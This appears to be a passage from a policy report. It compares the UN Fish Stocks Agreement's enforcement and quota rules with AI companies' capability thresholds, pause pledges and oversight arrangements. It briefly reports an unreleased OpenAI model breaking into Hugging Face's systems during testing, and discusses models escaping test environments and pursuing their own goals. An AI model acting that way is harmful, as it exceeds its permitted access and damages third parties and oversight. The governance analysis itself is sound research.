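Squid in the southwest Atlantic are an example of the second problem. Large foreign fleets catch them just outside Argentina's zone, and no RFMO manages them. Article 8(5) obliges the States concerned to set one up, but Argentina and China are not parties to the Agreement. Argentina also disputes British sovereignty over the Falkland Islands (Malvinas), and its declarations on the Agreement rejected the United Kingdom's inclusion of the islands. Argentina and the United Kingdom would have to set that dispute aside to manage the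 squid together.

### Access only for those who accept the rules

The Agreement works around the consent rule by making access to the fish conditional. Under Article 8(3), States that fish a managed stock on the high seas must cooperate by either joining the RFMO or agreeing to apply its measures without joining (United Nations, 1995). Under Article 8(4), only States that do one or the other "shall have access to the fishery resources to which those measures apply".

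Under Article 17, a State that neither joins the regional fisheries organization nor agrees to apply its measures still has a duty to cooperate in conserving the stock, and it must not authorize its vessels to fish for it. A member that objects to a catch limit is treated less strictly, because Article 8(4) doesn't require members to accept every measure to have access.

These articles bind only parties to the Agreement. A party that stays out of an RFMO has consented in advance to being shut out of the fishery, so excluding it does not break the consent rule. A State that has joined neither the Agreement nor the RFMO has given no such consent. If it is a party to the 1982 Convention, it still has a duty to cooperate under that treaty, and many lawyers regard the duty as customary law, which binds States without a treaty. But a duty to cooperate is weaker than a duty to stay out of the fishery,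 because a State could negotiate in good faith, fail to get the quota it wanted, and claim that it had cooperated.

Taiwan has one of the largest tuna fleets, but most governments do not recognize it as a State, so it needed separate treatment. The Agreement calls such participants "fishing entities". Article 17(3) requires RFMO members to ask fishing entities to apply the rules in practice, and entitles those entities to benefits in proportion to their commitment.

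Article 33 requires parties to the Agreement to encourage other States to join, and to take measures consistent with international law to deter those States' vessels from undermining the Agreement. It doesn't impose any duties on the non-parties themselves.

### Boarding at sea

Article 21 makes an exception to the flag State's exclusive control of its vessels on the high seas, which the United Nations (1995) text sets out in stages:

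1. Inspectors from a party that belongs to the RFMO may board a fishing vessel of any other party in the RFMO's high seas area, even if the vessel's flag State is not a member.
2. If they find clear grounds for believing that it has broken the rules, they secure evidence and notify the flag State.
3. The flag State has three working days to respond. It must either investigate, and take enforcement action if the evidence warrants it, or authorize the inspecting State to investigate.
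4. If the violation is serious and the flag State does neither, the inspectors may stay on board and, where appropriate, require the master to bring the vessel to port.
5. The flag State may take over the case at any time, and the inspecting State must then release the vessel to it on request.

Serious violations include fishing without a quota where the regional fisheries management organization (RFMO) requires one, so a boat from a non-member is particularly exposed to this charge. But the flag State controls any punishment at the last stage, and a government that wants to protect its fleet can take the case back and then do little with it.

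Austria, in line with the EU's declaration, stated that a decision by its prosecutors not to pursue a case does not count as a failure to act. On that reading, a flag State could drop every case and inspectors would never be entitled to bring a vessel into port. Canada declared that it would not be bound by any declaration that changed the Agreement's legal effect. Article 19 supports a stricter reading than Austria's, since it requires a full investigation and penalties severe enough to discourage violations.

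Boarding also depends on who has joined the Agreement. Inspectors cannot use Article 21 to board a Chinese vessel, because China is not a party, though an RFMO to which China belongs could adopt its own boarding rules. Stateless vessels are easier to board because they have no flag State to object. Under Article 21(17), a State may board a vessel if it has reasonable grounds for suspecting that the vessel is stateless.

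| Flag State's position | Main restriction on its vessels | May foreign inspectors board on the high seas? |
|---|---|---|
| Party to the Agreement and member of the RFMO | The RFMO's measures | Yes |
| Party to the Agreement only | No authorization to fish the managed stock | Yes |
| Member of the RFMO only | The RFMO's measures | Only under the RFMO's own rules |
| Neither | A general duty to cooperate | Only with the flag State's consent |

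### Ports

A State can control its own ports without a foreign government's consent. Article 23 gives port States a right and a duty to support conservation measures. They may inspect the documents, gear and catch of any fishing vessel that enters port voluntarily. They may also ban landings if they establish that the catch was taken in a way that undermined those measures. Port controls can therefore apply to vessels in every row of the table.

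Two conditions limit this power. The port State may not discriminate against any State's vessels, and it must establish how the vessel caught the fish, which is difficult when nobody saw the catch. NAFO dealt with the second condition in 1997 by reversing the burden of proof. Its members presume that any non-member vessel sighted fishing in NAFO's area has undermined the rules, and the vessel may not land regulated species unless it can show otherwise.

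Port closures can also lead to trade disputes. In 2000 the European Community brought a case against Chile at the World Trade Organization (WTO) because Chile had closed its ports to European boats carrying swordfish. The two sides settled, so the WTO never ruled on whether conservation justified the closure. When Chile joined the Agreement in 2016, it declared that Article 23 does not stop a port State from taking stricter measures than the Agreement provides for.

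A boat refused by one port can try another, so port controls work best when many countries apply them. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that the Agreement's 2006 review conference recommended a binding treaty on minimum standards for ports. States adopted one through FAO in 2009, and it entered into force in 2016. Like the Agreement, the treaty binds only its parties, but a boat gains little from its flag State staying out if the ports near the fishing grounds are in countries that have joined.

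### Trade bans and what the targeted States did

ICCAT began pressuring non-members before the Agreement existed. In the early 1990s it started requiring each bluefin import to carry a document naming the flag of the vessel that caught the fish. Importers could then see how much bluefin came from non-members, whose governments often reported no catch. In 1994 ICCAT adopted a procedure for identifying and warning these States, and for recommending that its members ban bluefin imports from them.

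ICCAT used the procedure against Belize, Honduras and Panama in 1996. The bans took effect in 1997 for Belize and Honduras and in 1998 for Panama. Panama joined ICCAT in 1998, and the commission agreed to lift the ban on Panama the next year. Honduras joined in 2001 and Belize in 2005. Belize also ratified the Fish Stocks Agreement in 2005, and Panama acceded in 2008, according to the United Nations treaty record. Honduras is still not a party.

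The timing suggests that the ban worked on Panama, which joined within a year of losing the market. Japan, the main buyer, was an ICCAT member, so sellers had few other buyers. The ban's effect on Belize is less clear, because Belize joined eight years later, and other pressures on its shipping register had time to build up.

The bans had less effect on the boats. Honduras and Panama were flags of convenience, meaning they registered ships with few real links to the country. An owner could move to another register faster than ICCAT could agree on a new ban. In 2000 ICCAT recommended bans on bigeye tuna from Belize, Cambodia, Honduras, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines. Two of them had been targets in 1996. Even when a government joined ICCAT, the boats that caused the problem were not necessarily under control.

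### Lists of vessels

Blacklists target individual vessels rather than their flag States. If a vessel has undermined an RFMO's measures, Article 20(7) lets members take lawful action to deter it from fishing in the region until its flag State takes appropriate action. Many RFMOs now publish lists of such vessels, and members agree not to license or register them or let them land fish.

The toothfish boat *Thunder* shows how an owner can get around a blacklist. CCAMLR blacklisted it in 2006, but it went on fishing in the Antarctic for years under a series of names and flags. Its last flag was that of Nigeria, which was not a member of CCAMLR but had been a party to the Agreement since 2009, and so had a duty not to authorize fishing for managed straddling stocks. Nigeria struck the boat off its register only in March 2015, three months after Sea Shepherd activists began following it and a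 month before it sank.

A list of authorized vessels is harder to evade than a blacklist. ICCAT adopted both in 2002. A blacklist works only if officials recognize a listed boat, which may have changed its name. If members accept fish only from authorized boats, changing the name doesn't help, because the owner still has to get a government to put the boat on the list.

Catch documents, like those ICCAT later required for bluefin, apply the same idea to the fish. CCAMLR has required them for toothfish since 2000. Estimates of illegal toothfish catches fell steeply over the following years, but the documents explain only part of the decline. Australia and France were also patrolling their Antarctic waters and seizing boats, and illegal fishing had already depleted some stocks. The documents also depend on honest officials, because a corrupt or careless flag State can certify an illegal catch.

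### Is there any quota left for a newcomer?

Trade pressure makes staying outside less profitable, but a State also needs a reason to join. If existing members hold the entire TAC, the access that Article 8(4) offers leaves a new member with nothing to catch. NAFO came close to admitting this in a 1999 resolution, which warned possible new members that its stocks were fully allocated and that their opportunities would probably be limited to new fisheries and a small share set aside for "others".

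The example stock shows how pressure and quota work together. The outsider catches 24 while the members hold back to protect the stock. If port closures and import bans halve the price of its fish, the outsider earns only what 12 would earn at full price (ignoring fishing costs), so it gains by joining for any quota above 12. With a quota of 15, the members catch 81 instead of 72, and both sides are better off. Without these measures, the outsider would want a quota of at least 24, and the members would gain nothing by admitting it.

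Under the Agreement, States with a "real interest" in a fishery may join the RFMO, and the terms of membership may not exclude them or discriminate against them. Article 10(i) requires members to agree on how they will accommodate new members' fishing interests. But the Agreement does not define "real interest" or set a minimum share for new members.

Article 11 lists what members must take into account when they decide a newcomer's rights. Some criteria favour existing members, at least when a stock is already heavily fished: the state of the stock, the present level of fishing, and each State's contribution to conservation, data and research. Rich countries with long-established fleets have had more opportunity to contribute. Other criteria favour newcomers from the region: the needs of coastal communities and States that depend on fishing, and the interests of developing States in whose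 waters the stock also occurs. The article doesn't rank these criteria, and existing members apply them.

Critics can therefore object that limited access protects incumbents. A country that built its fleet early, often with subsidies, receives quota based on its catch history. A country that was too poor to fish then has no history, and the rules stop it from building one. The objection is especially hard to answer when the early fleets caused the depletion that left no fish to spare. Under Article 24, States are not to shift a disproportionate burden of conservation onto developing countries, and under Article 25 they are to help such countries take part in high seas fisheries. Developing States' access to those fisheries was still on the agenda at the 2023 review conference, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

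The usual reply is that open entry would ruin the stock for everyone, including the newcomers. In McWhinnie's model, going from five States to ten cuts the combined catch from 75 to 60. This is a good argument for fixing the total catch, but it doesn't justify any particular division of it. A total allowable catch of 96 is equally safe for the stock whether five States share it or fifteen, provided they all keep to their quotas. Existing members are entitled to refuse a higher total, but they need a separate argument for keeping the whole catch themselves.

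Fleets will not accept cuts to rebuild a stock if newcomers are going to take the extra fish. Members would have little reason to fish less for ten years to bring the example stock back from 200 if they then had to share the recovery equally with every State that applied. Under Article 11, contributions to conservation count, which supports a larger share for the States that made the cuts, though not a permanent claim to the whole catch.

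In practice, newcomers receive small allocations. In 2023, SPRFMO gave each of three new entrants 1,100 tonnes of jack mackerel, about 0.1% of the TAC. A State that gets nothing may be able to challenge the decision, as Russia did in 2013, but some RFMOs, such as the IOTC, have no outside review. Members could also reserve part of any future increase for new entrants, so nobody's present catch has to fall. If the example stock recovered from 500 to 600, its TAC would rise from 80 to 96, and reserving half of the increase would give newcomers 8. This is much harder to offer when a stock is shrinking.

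## How are AI capability thresholds written, and what happened when they were reached?

Fishing States that disagree over a newcomer's quota still share a limit, but AI companies do not. Each company writes its own capability thresholds, tests its own models against them, and decides what to do about the results. A few laws require companies to publish such rules and follow them.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that triggers safeguards or a halt. One example is the ability to help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared the policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that eight of the policies included conditions for halting development.

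Anthropic published the first of these policies on 19 September 2023. OpenAI followed on 18 December (AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*) and Google DeepMind on 17 May 2024. Four days later, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed voluntary commitments. They agreed to define the point at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that point.

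### Six questions from Annex II

Annex II and Article 6 of the Fish Stocks Agreement suggest six questions to ask about any threshold. The companies did not write their policies with fisheries in mind, so applying these questions to AI is an inference. The table covers three company policies: version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, and version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). It also covers the safety chapter of the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act.

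| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the threshold measurable? | Mostly not, but one has a number | Mostly not, but a few have numbers | Mostly not | Companies must define measurable tiers, which they choose themselves |
| Is there an earlier warning level? | Only for chemical and biological weapons | Yes, "High" comes before "Critical" | Yes, tracked levels and early-warning tests | At least one tier must be one the model has not reached |
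| Is the action fixed? | Planned safeguards, with delay only under conditions about competitors | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical | Security levels, with other safeguards decided case by case | Proceed only if the risk is acceptable |
| Who makes the finding? | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Management, advised by an internal group | Internal bodies | The company, which reports to the EU's AI Office |
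| What applies when evidence is poor? | The company's judgment, explained in a published report | The company's judgment | Some safeguards start before a model reaches the level | A safety margin that allows for uncertainty |
| Who may change the rule? | The board, after consulting a separate trust | OpenAI | Google | Each company may change its own framework, but must tell the AI Office |

Most of the thresholds are descriptions that leave a lot to judgment. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls OpenAI's High level for cyberattacks vague and its Critical level extremely high. Anthropic accepts that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold.

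Thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research are the closest to numerical. Anthropic's threshold can be met in either of two ways. The first is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that AI progress is at least twice as fast as it would otherwise be and twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase.

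Suppose models used to improve by 10 points a year on some index. If they now improve by 20 points a year, and AI research tools plausibly explain much of the increase, the second test is met. But if a chip shortage cuts the progress people would make without AI tools to 5 points a year, and the tools double that to 10, the test is not met. Anthropic did not settle this question until July 2026, and wrote that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

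Anthropic's first policy also had a buffer, meant to leave room for a sixfold increase in computing power between a tested model and a threshold. Anthropic dropped the figure in October 2024 because testing methods were too immature to show how large the buffer should be. ICES, by contrast, uses a larger buffer for fish stocks when the assessment is less certain.

In April 2026, by contrast, Google added "tracked capability levels" below its existing critical capability levels. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the addition but finds the new governance section thin and notes that the framework still relies on the company's own judgment.

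The companies can also revise their rules much faster than States can amend Annex II. Anthropic has issued eight revisions since 2023, five of them in 2026. Some tightened the policy, including one that gave the trust the power to request outside reviews. OpenAI removed mass manipulation from its list of critical risks in 2025, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*.

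### Treating a doubtful model as dangerous

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* (2025), the company had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, which was its test for High capability. It treated the system as High anyway and turned on the matching safeguards. Article 6(2) asks fisheries managers for this kind of caution.

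Anthropic had made a similar decision two months earlier, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its third level of safeguards, ASL-3, after tests suggested that the model might help novices make biological weapons. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* quotes Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, as saying that the company's modelling suggested this "might be possible".

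Neither decision required much sacrifice, since the safeguards mainly blocked a narrow range of requests and both products went on sale. The decisions are good evidence that companies will act on weak evidence when they lose little by doing so, but they don't show what a company would do if acting meant canceling a launch.

Anthropic also broke a 2023 promise when it released Claude. It had said it would define the fourth level of safeguards, including early-warning tests, by the time it reached the third. Obsolete found that the company had published thresholds for the fourth level but not the tests. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the company had replaced it in October 2024. That is true, but the promise was meant to settle the next response before anyone needed it.

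### GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks. A model is at that level, roughly, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards while such a model is being developed. In April 2025 OpenAI had not worked out what those safeguards should be, and the framework called for a halt to further development until it had. OpenAI had therefore set the halt in advance, but it would also decide when the halt could end.

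The decision took less than a month:

- On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for Astra, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It suspended internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls.
- On 18 August, it reported "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold (OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026)). It had also paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release.
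- On 1 September, it confirmed the Critical level in *Path to Astra* (2026).
- On 3 September, it began to release Astra. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers can use the full cyber functions.

OpenAI restricted the model before it was sure, and some of its work stopped. That counts in favour of thresholds, but the threshold may not have been the main cause. In July, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI gave both events as reasons for strengthening its safeguards.

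The break-in is also a reason to doubt where OpenAI had set the Critical threshold, because a model it had not classified as Critical attacked a real company. A lower threshold might not have prevented the attack, since poor containment during testing was partly to blame, but it would have required stronger safeguards during development sooner.

By 18 August OpenAI was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It had good reason to, since a rule that ends with "halt until we have decided what to do" is incomplete. But the company was writing the standard for Critical models while it had a Critical model waiting for release. Canadian officials similarly revised the limit for northern cod while the stock was below it.

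### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In 2023 Anthropic promised to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). The October 2024 version of its policy kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole policy and dropped the commitment. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, reported the change in *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026).

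Anthropic explained the change by pointing to a collective action problem. The total risk depends on every developer, so if one pauses while others continue with weak safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace. The developer that paused also loses the ability to do safety research on the strongest models. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. Kaplan told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

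What remains is a duty to delay under certain conditions. It applies to "highly capable" models, meaning those that pass the automated research threshold:

| Competitors' position | Must Anthropic delay? |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have such a model | Yes, until it has a strong safety argument or loses its lead |
| Strong evidence that all who have or will soon have one can make a strong safety argument | Yes, until its own safeguards are at least as good |
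| At least one is close behind, with weak safeguards | No |
| Not known | No |

The last two rows follow from the first two. The policy requires no delay in the third row, the situation that Anthropic considers likely and rewrote the policy for. In the fourth, Anthropic has no duty to delay because it lacks information about its competitors, which reverses the Fish Stocks Agreement's rule on missing information. The company says it would still strongly consider pausing in cases the table does not cover.

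The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replied that Anthropic had broken promises that people had relied on, and had made it harder for companies and governments to trust each other. He credited Anthropic with announcing the change before it had to break the old rule. In a second post, he called the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change and now works at Anthropic, defends it. According to Mowshowitz, Karnofsky thinks it was a mistake to make such specific commitments and prefers ambitious public goals.

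Anthropic's argument is a reasonable one against pausing alone. It explains less well why the company changed its mind, because Anthropic already had competitors in 2023. A promise to pause is useful mainly when pausing would hurt the company, and rivals who see a company withdraw such a promise under pressure have less reason to make their own. But the early policy did influence others. OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote frameworks within eight months.

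The timing also gives reason for suspicion. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic reported that its latest model did not cross the automated research threshold then in force, but that confidently ruling out a crossing was "becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing the threshold would have required the company to argue that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing their own goals. Anthropic published a report on that risk anyway, so it was not simply avoiding the work.

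### The automated research threshold

The revised threshold became relevant nine months later. From mid-August to late October 2026, METR studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. It also found that Anthropic's public August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

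METR published these findings on 5 November. Its researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have been crossed already, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, had warned investors in its 2 November filing that it might be nearing the threshold. In the 10 November version, it treated the threshold as met, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, which relies on a report by Gizmodo. The order of events suggests that METR's report played a part, but Anthropic had also been working on its own analysis.

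METR put the speed-up at between 1.3 and 3 times, with a central estimate of 2, so the chance that the true figure was above 2 was about one-half. ICCAT's albacore rule would also have required action at a central estimate of 2, because it uses the median. If METR's range is a 95% interval, a rule like ICES's, which allows only a 5% chance of being past the limit, would have required action once the central estimate reached about 1.4.

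Outsiders cannot easily check the figure because Anthropic redacted much of METR's report. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to verify. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up. Passing the threshold should make checking a little easier, because Anthropic's policy requires an outside reviewer to see the full version of any heavily redacted risk report covering a model that has passed it, and to comment on the report publicly.

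Anthropic's other planned responses are safeguards: research into much stronger security, complete logs of AI development inside the company, systematic tests of how its models behave, and better attempts to break its own protections. None requires the company to stop training.

Anthropic did delay training, though. On 30 November, chief executive Dario Amodei said it had moved the start of its next frontier model's training from November to January. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company also moved more than 100 extra employees to safety work, and that Amodei said no security or safety incident had prompted the delay. In October, the company had disclosed that it paused training for more than a month to protect its models against theft (CNA's *Anthropic discloses month-long training pause, AI security breaches in IPO filing*). The two announcements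 may overlap.

The policy probably did not require this delay. Amodei described the leading American companies as often only a few months apart, so Anthropic could hardly have had clear evidence that no competitor would soon catch up. Anthropic therefore paused for at least six weeks despite having withdrawn its promise to pause, which someone taking the harshest view of the February change would not have expected. But outsiders could not have counted on the pause, and Anthropic alone decides when the new safeguards are good enough to resume.

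### Voluntary and binding rules

Lawmakers have drawn on company thresholds. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* traces the influence of the early frameworks on California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risks, to follow their published framework, and to explain any important change to it within 30 days. The law does not set the thresholds, so a company can choose a very high one and comply without doing much, but a company that ignores its own rule now risks a fine. New York's law takes effect in January 2027.

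Some companies keep their legal commitments in a separate document. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to meet the Californian and European rules, while its Preparedness Framework also covers internal practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework too. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company whose complaints Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says this framework is weaker than the main policy and has no binding rules for models used only inside the company. If he is right, Anthropic could depart from its main policy on those models without breaking its legally enforceable framework.

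The EU code goes further on uncertainty. Signatories agree to proceed only if they find the risks acceptable after allowing a margin for the limits of their tests and safeguards. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act's underlying duties are binding, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover for breaching them. Each company still sets its own risk tiers and is the first to judge whether a risk is acceptable.

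The United States has no comparable federal law. In September 2026, six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In June, Amodei had asked for mandatory government testing and for the government to have the power to block dangerous models (Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026)). In October, Calvin complained that a draft bill from Anthropic would override parts of state law and make it very hard for the federal government to block a model.

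In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside companies, "speed limits" on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of development. According to Mathur, regulators could block internal training as well as commercial release if they found the risk unacceptable. That would take the final decision away from the company, which none of the three company policies does. Amodei still considers a general pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

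## Which lessons from fisheries apply to AI thresholds, and which do not?

Writers on AI thresholds have mostly drawn on fields other than fisheries. The Centre for Future Generations' *Establishing AI risk thresholds* compares AI with nuclear energy, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation. *Silicon Boundaries* (Thomä and Caldecott, 2026) starts from planetary boundaries, the limits environmental scientists have proposed for climate change, freshwater use and other pressures on the Earth. It lists more than thirty possible boundaries for AI and related technologies but does not yet define a threshold for any of them.

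Fisheries appear in this literature in passing. The law article *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that States must regulate AI even without scientific certainty, and a footnote lists the Fish Stocks Agreement among treaties that recognize precaution. *Why AGI is not like climate change* uses overfishing as a standard example of failed cooperation. The comparison below between reference points for fish and capability thresholds for AI is an inference from the fisheries record and does not come from these papers.

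### Deciding the action in advance

If parties agree on a threshold but not on the response to crossing it, they have to negotiate that response when the stakes are highest. This happened with north-east Atlantic mackerel in 2025, and four coastal States set a total catch far above the scientific advice.

Deciding early also imposes little burden. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that an if-then commitment, which promises a measure if some tripwire is triggered, need not slow AI development until then. The only work needed before that is designing and running the tests. Chatham House suggests having whole agreements ready for an AI crisis, and cites as a precedent an amendment to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of industrial gases. The United States led the drafting, and the text was ready years before governments agreed to the phase-down in 2016.

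Fisheries managers can respond to most problems by reducing the catch, which leaves more fish in the water whatever made the stock shrink. AI developers have no such control short of stopping. A safeguard against a model that helps people make weapons may do nothing about a model that breaks out of its test environment, and the right safeguard may not exist yet when the company writes the threshold. A halt can serve as the default until it does, but then the rule also has to specify who decides whether the new safeguard is good enough, a decision OpenAI's framework left to OpenAI.

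Companies may also ignore the rule. Experts quoted in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) doubted that companies facing competition would halt at a threshold. Mengesha, in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, adds that companies resist written triggers because they limit what managers can do under pressure. He proposes a public registry in which companies and government agencies file dated if-then plans. A company could also post a bond and lose it if it failed to act when its own trigger was met. The bond would make it expensive to carry on as before, a little like the threatened trade ban on bluefin tuna.

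### Acting before the limit

Sloping harvest control rules start cutting catches while a stock is well above its limit. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Harvest Control Rules* (2016) describes a study at one tuna RFMO in which sloping rules generally left more fish in the sea than constant ones and lowered yearly catches only slightly. Sloping rules that allowed larger catches from a healthy stock typically required harsher cuts later. An AI developer that tightened its controls as its models improved should likewise face a less abrupt change at the threshold.

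However, a declining stock usually passes through the values between its threshold and its limit, so scientists who assess it regularly have a fair chance of noticing the decline before it reaches the limit. A new AI model may pass both its warning level and its capability threshold between one test and the next. Testing during training would shorten the gap between tests, but it would not help with an ability that nobody thought to test for.

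A gradual response also suits some AI decisions better than others. A developer can widen or narrow access to a model by degrees, so something like a sloping rule could govern its release. Whether cutting a dangerous model's training by 30% would achieve anything useful is less clear.

### Provisional thresholds

AI resembles a fishery with very little data. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), which draws on 166 experts, reports that it is still unclear which thresholds would be appropriate and how to set them. For such fisheries, the California Department of Fish and Wildlife's *Harvest Control Rules* allows managers to set limits by expert judgment, but advises pairing them with monitoring that will reduce the uncertainty.

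Uncertainty about a threshold can discourage cooperation. Mengesha cites experiments in which players contribute to a common effort to avoid a climate catastrophe. When players were unsure where the catastrophic threshold lay or what would happen if they crossed it, contributions collapsed, even among those who wanted to cooperate and understood the stakes. Each player expected the others to contribute less. A provisional threshold could help because AI developers would know what their rivals have agreed to treat as dangerous. But they still would not know where the danger begins, and the experiments suggest that this uncertainty also discourages cooperation.

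Annex II lets States borrow a reference point from a similar, better-known stock. AI has no obvious equivalent, so some proposals use a substitute measure. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty that would require strict oversight of any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers can estimate how much a model will use before training begins, so the threshold resembles a limit on fishing effort. But better training methods let developers get more capability from the same computing power, just as better sonar lets a boat catch more fish per day. The threshold would therefore have to come down over time to give the same protection.

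*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes a more direct approach, stating how much risk is too much. For example, a threshold could allow a model to add no more than a few percentage points to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. ICES's 5% standard for fish stocks is such a threshold. ICES can use it because scientists can estimate the chance that a stock is below its limit. Estimates of how a model would change criminals' behaviour are much more speculative.

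### Who pays for stopping

The mackerel States often accepted the total catch that scientists recommended but failed to agree on how to divide it. AI developers have a similar problem, since the benefits of caution are spread widely while the burden falls on whoever slows down. Tech Policy Press' *After Paris* draws a warning from the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, which did not oblige China to cut its emissions. American politicians objected that the US economy would suffer while China's grew on cheap coal.

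A pause in AI development needs agreement on who stops and what they get in return. Fisheries offer only limited help, because negotiators can divide a catch by the tonne, trade it or carry it over to the next year, while a technological lead is much harder to share. A State that reduces its catch also regains some of it when the stock recovers, but a company that pauses may lose its lead for good.

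Computing power is one thing negotiators could divide. Thomä and Caldecott compare it to a carbon budget and suggest that some planned capacity might have to go unused. But they accept that its link to harm is much less direct than carbon's link to warming, because so much depends on how people use it and how society responds. They would consider limiting computing for personal consumption while expanding it for healthcare. Dividing the total could therefore share the burden of restraint without removing the danger.

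One defector also matters more in AI than in fisheries. If five fleets share a catch limit of 80 equally and one exceeds its share by a tenth, the total rises to only 81.6. But a single developer with a dangerous model and weak safeguards could cause a disaster. An AI agreement would therefore need nearly every capable developer to take part, which would give the last one to join a strong bargaining position.

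### Opt-outs and revisions

Members of the South Pacific body can object to a catch limit only on permitted grounds, while members of the Indian Ocean body can object for any reason. *AI red lines* identifies a similar weakness in company thresholds, many of which are so vague that a company can easily reinterpret them to allow its next, more powerful model. A list of permitted grounds for reinterpreting a threshold would make that harder to do unnoticed.

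But banning revisions would be a mistake. *Dynamic harvest control rules for fish stocks with time-varying productivity* (2026) compares rules for three fish stocks whose breeding success changes over time. Adaptive rules kept more fish in the sea during poor periods and increased catches when productivity improved. AI tests are changing too, so a threshold tied permanently to one test would soon be useless.

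The South Pacific timetable would be too slow for AI. An objection and its review can take more than three months, whereas OpenAI began releasing Astra 27 days after first saying that the model might be Critical. A review panel for AI would have to work much faster or have the power to delay a release until the panel finished its review.

The reviewers also need information that companies want to keep secret. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and needed approval from the company's legal and communications staff to publish the results. METR understood the approval step as a check for confidential material and changed none of its conclusions. But it warned readers not to rely on the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on information that wasn't public.

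### What cannot be undone

Fish stocks usually grow when fishing falls, although recovery isn't certain. Oceana UK (2025), a campaign group, reports that the southern part of the Northern Shelf cod stock has been below its critical threshold since 2017. Managers can still close a fishery and reopen it if the biomass recovers.

A trained model does not lose its abilities while its developer waits. Only the safeguards around it can improve, so an AI rule needs a different condition for ending a halt than a fishery rule does. It could require that outside testers fail to break the safeguards after a set amount of effort.

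*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* argues that people may get only one chance to keep control of advanced AI, and that its spread is hard to contain because it is code. How far this applies to a model depends on who has a copy. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can withdraw it in hours, much faster than a fish stock recovers. Once the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) or a thief copies them, nobody can be sure of getting every copy back.

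The risks that fisheries bodies accept look far too high for AI thresholds. If ten models each have an independent 5% chance of being past a dangerous threshold, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of them is. Fisheries managers can often correct a mistake like this by cutting the catch, but a developer cannot correct it after losing control of the model's weights.

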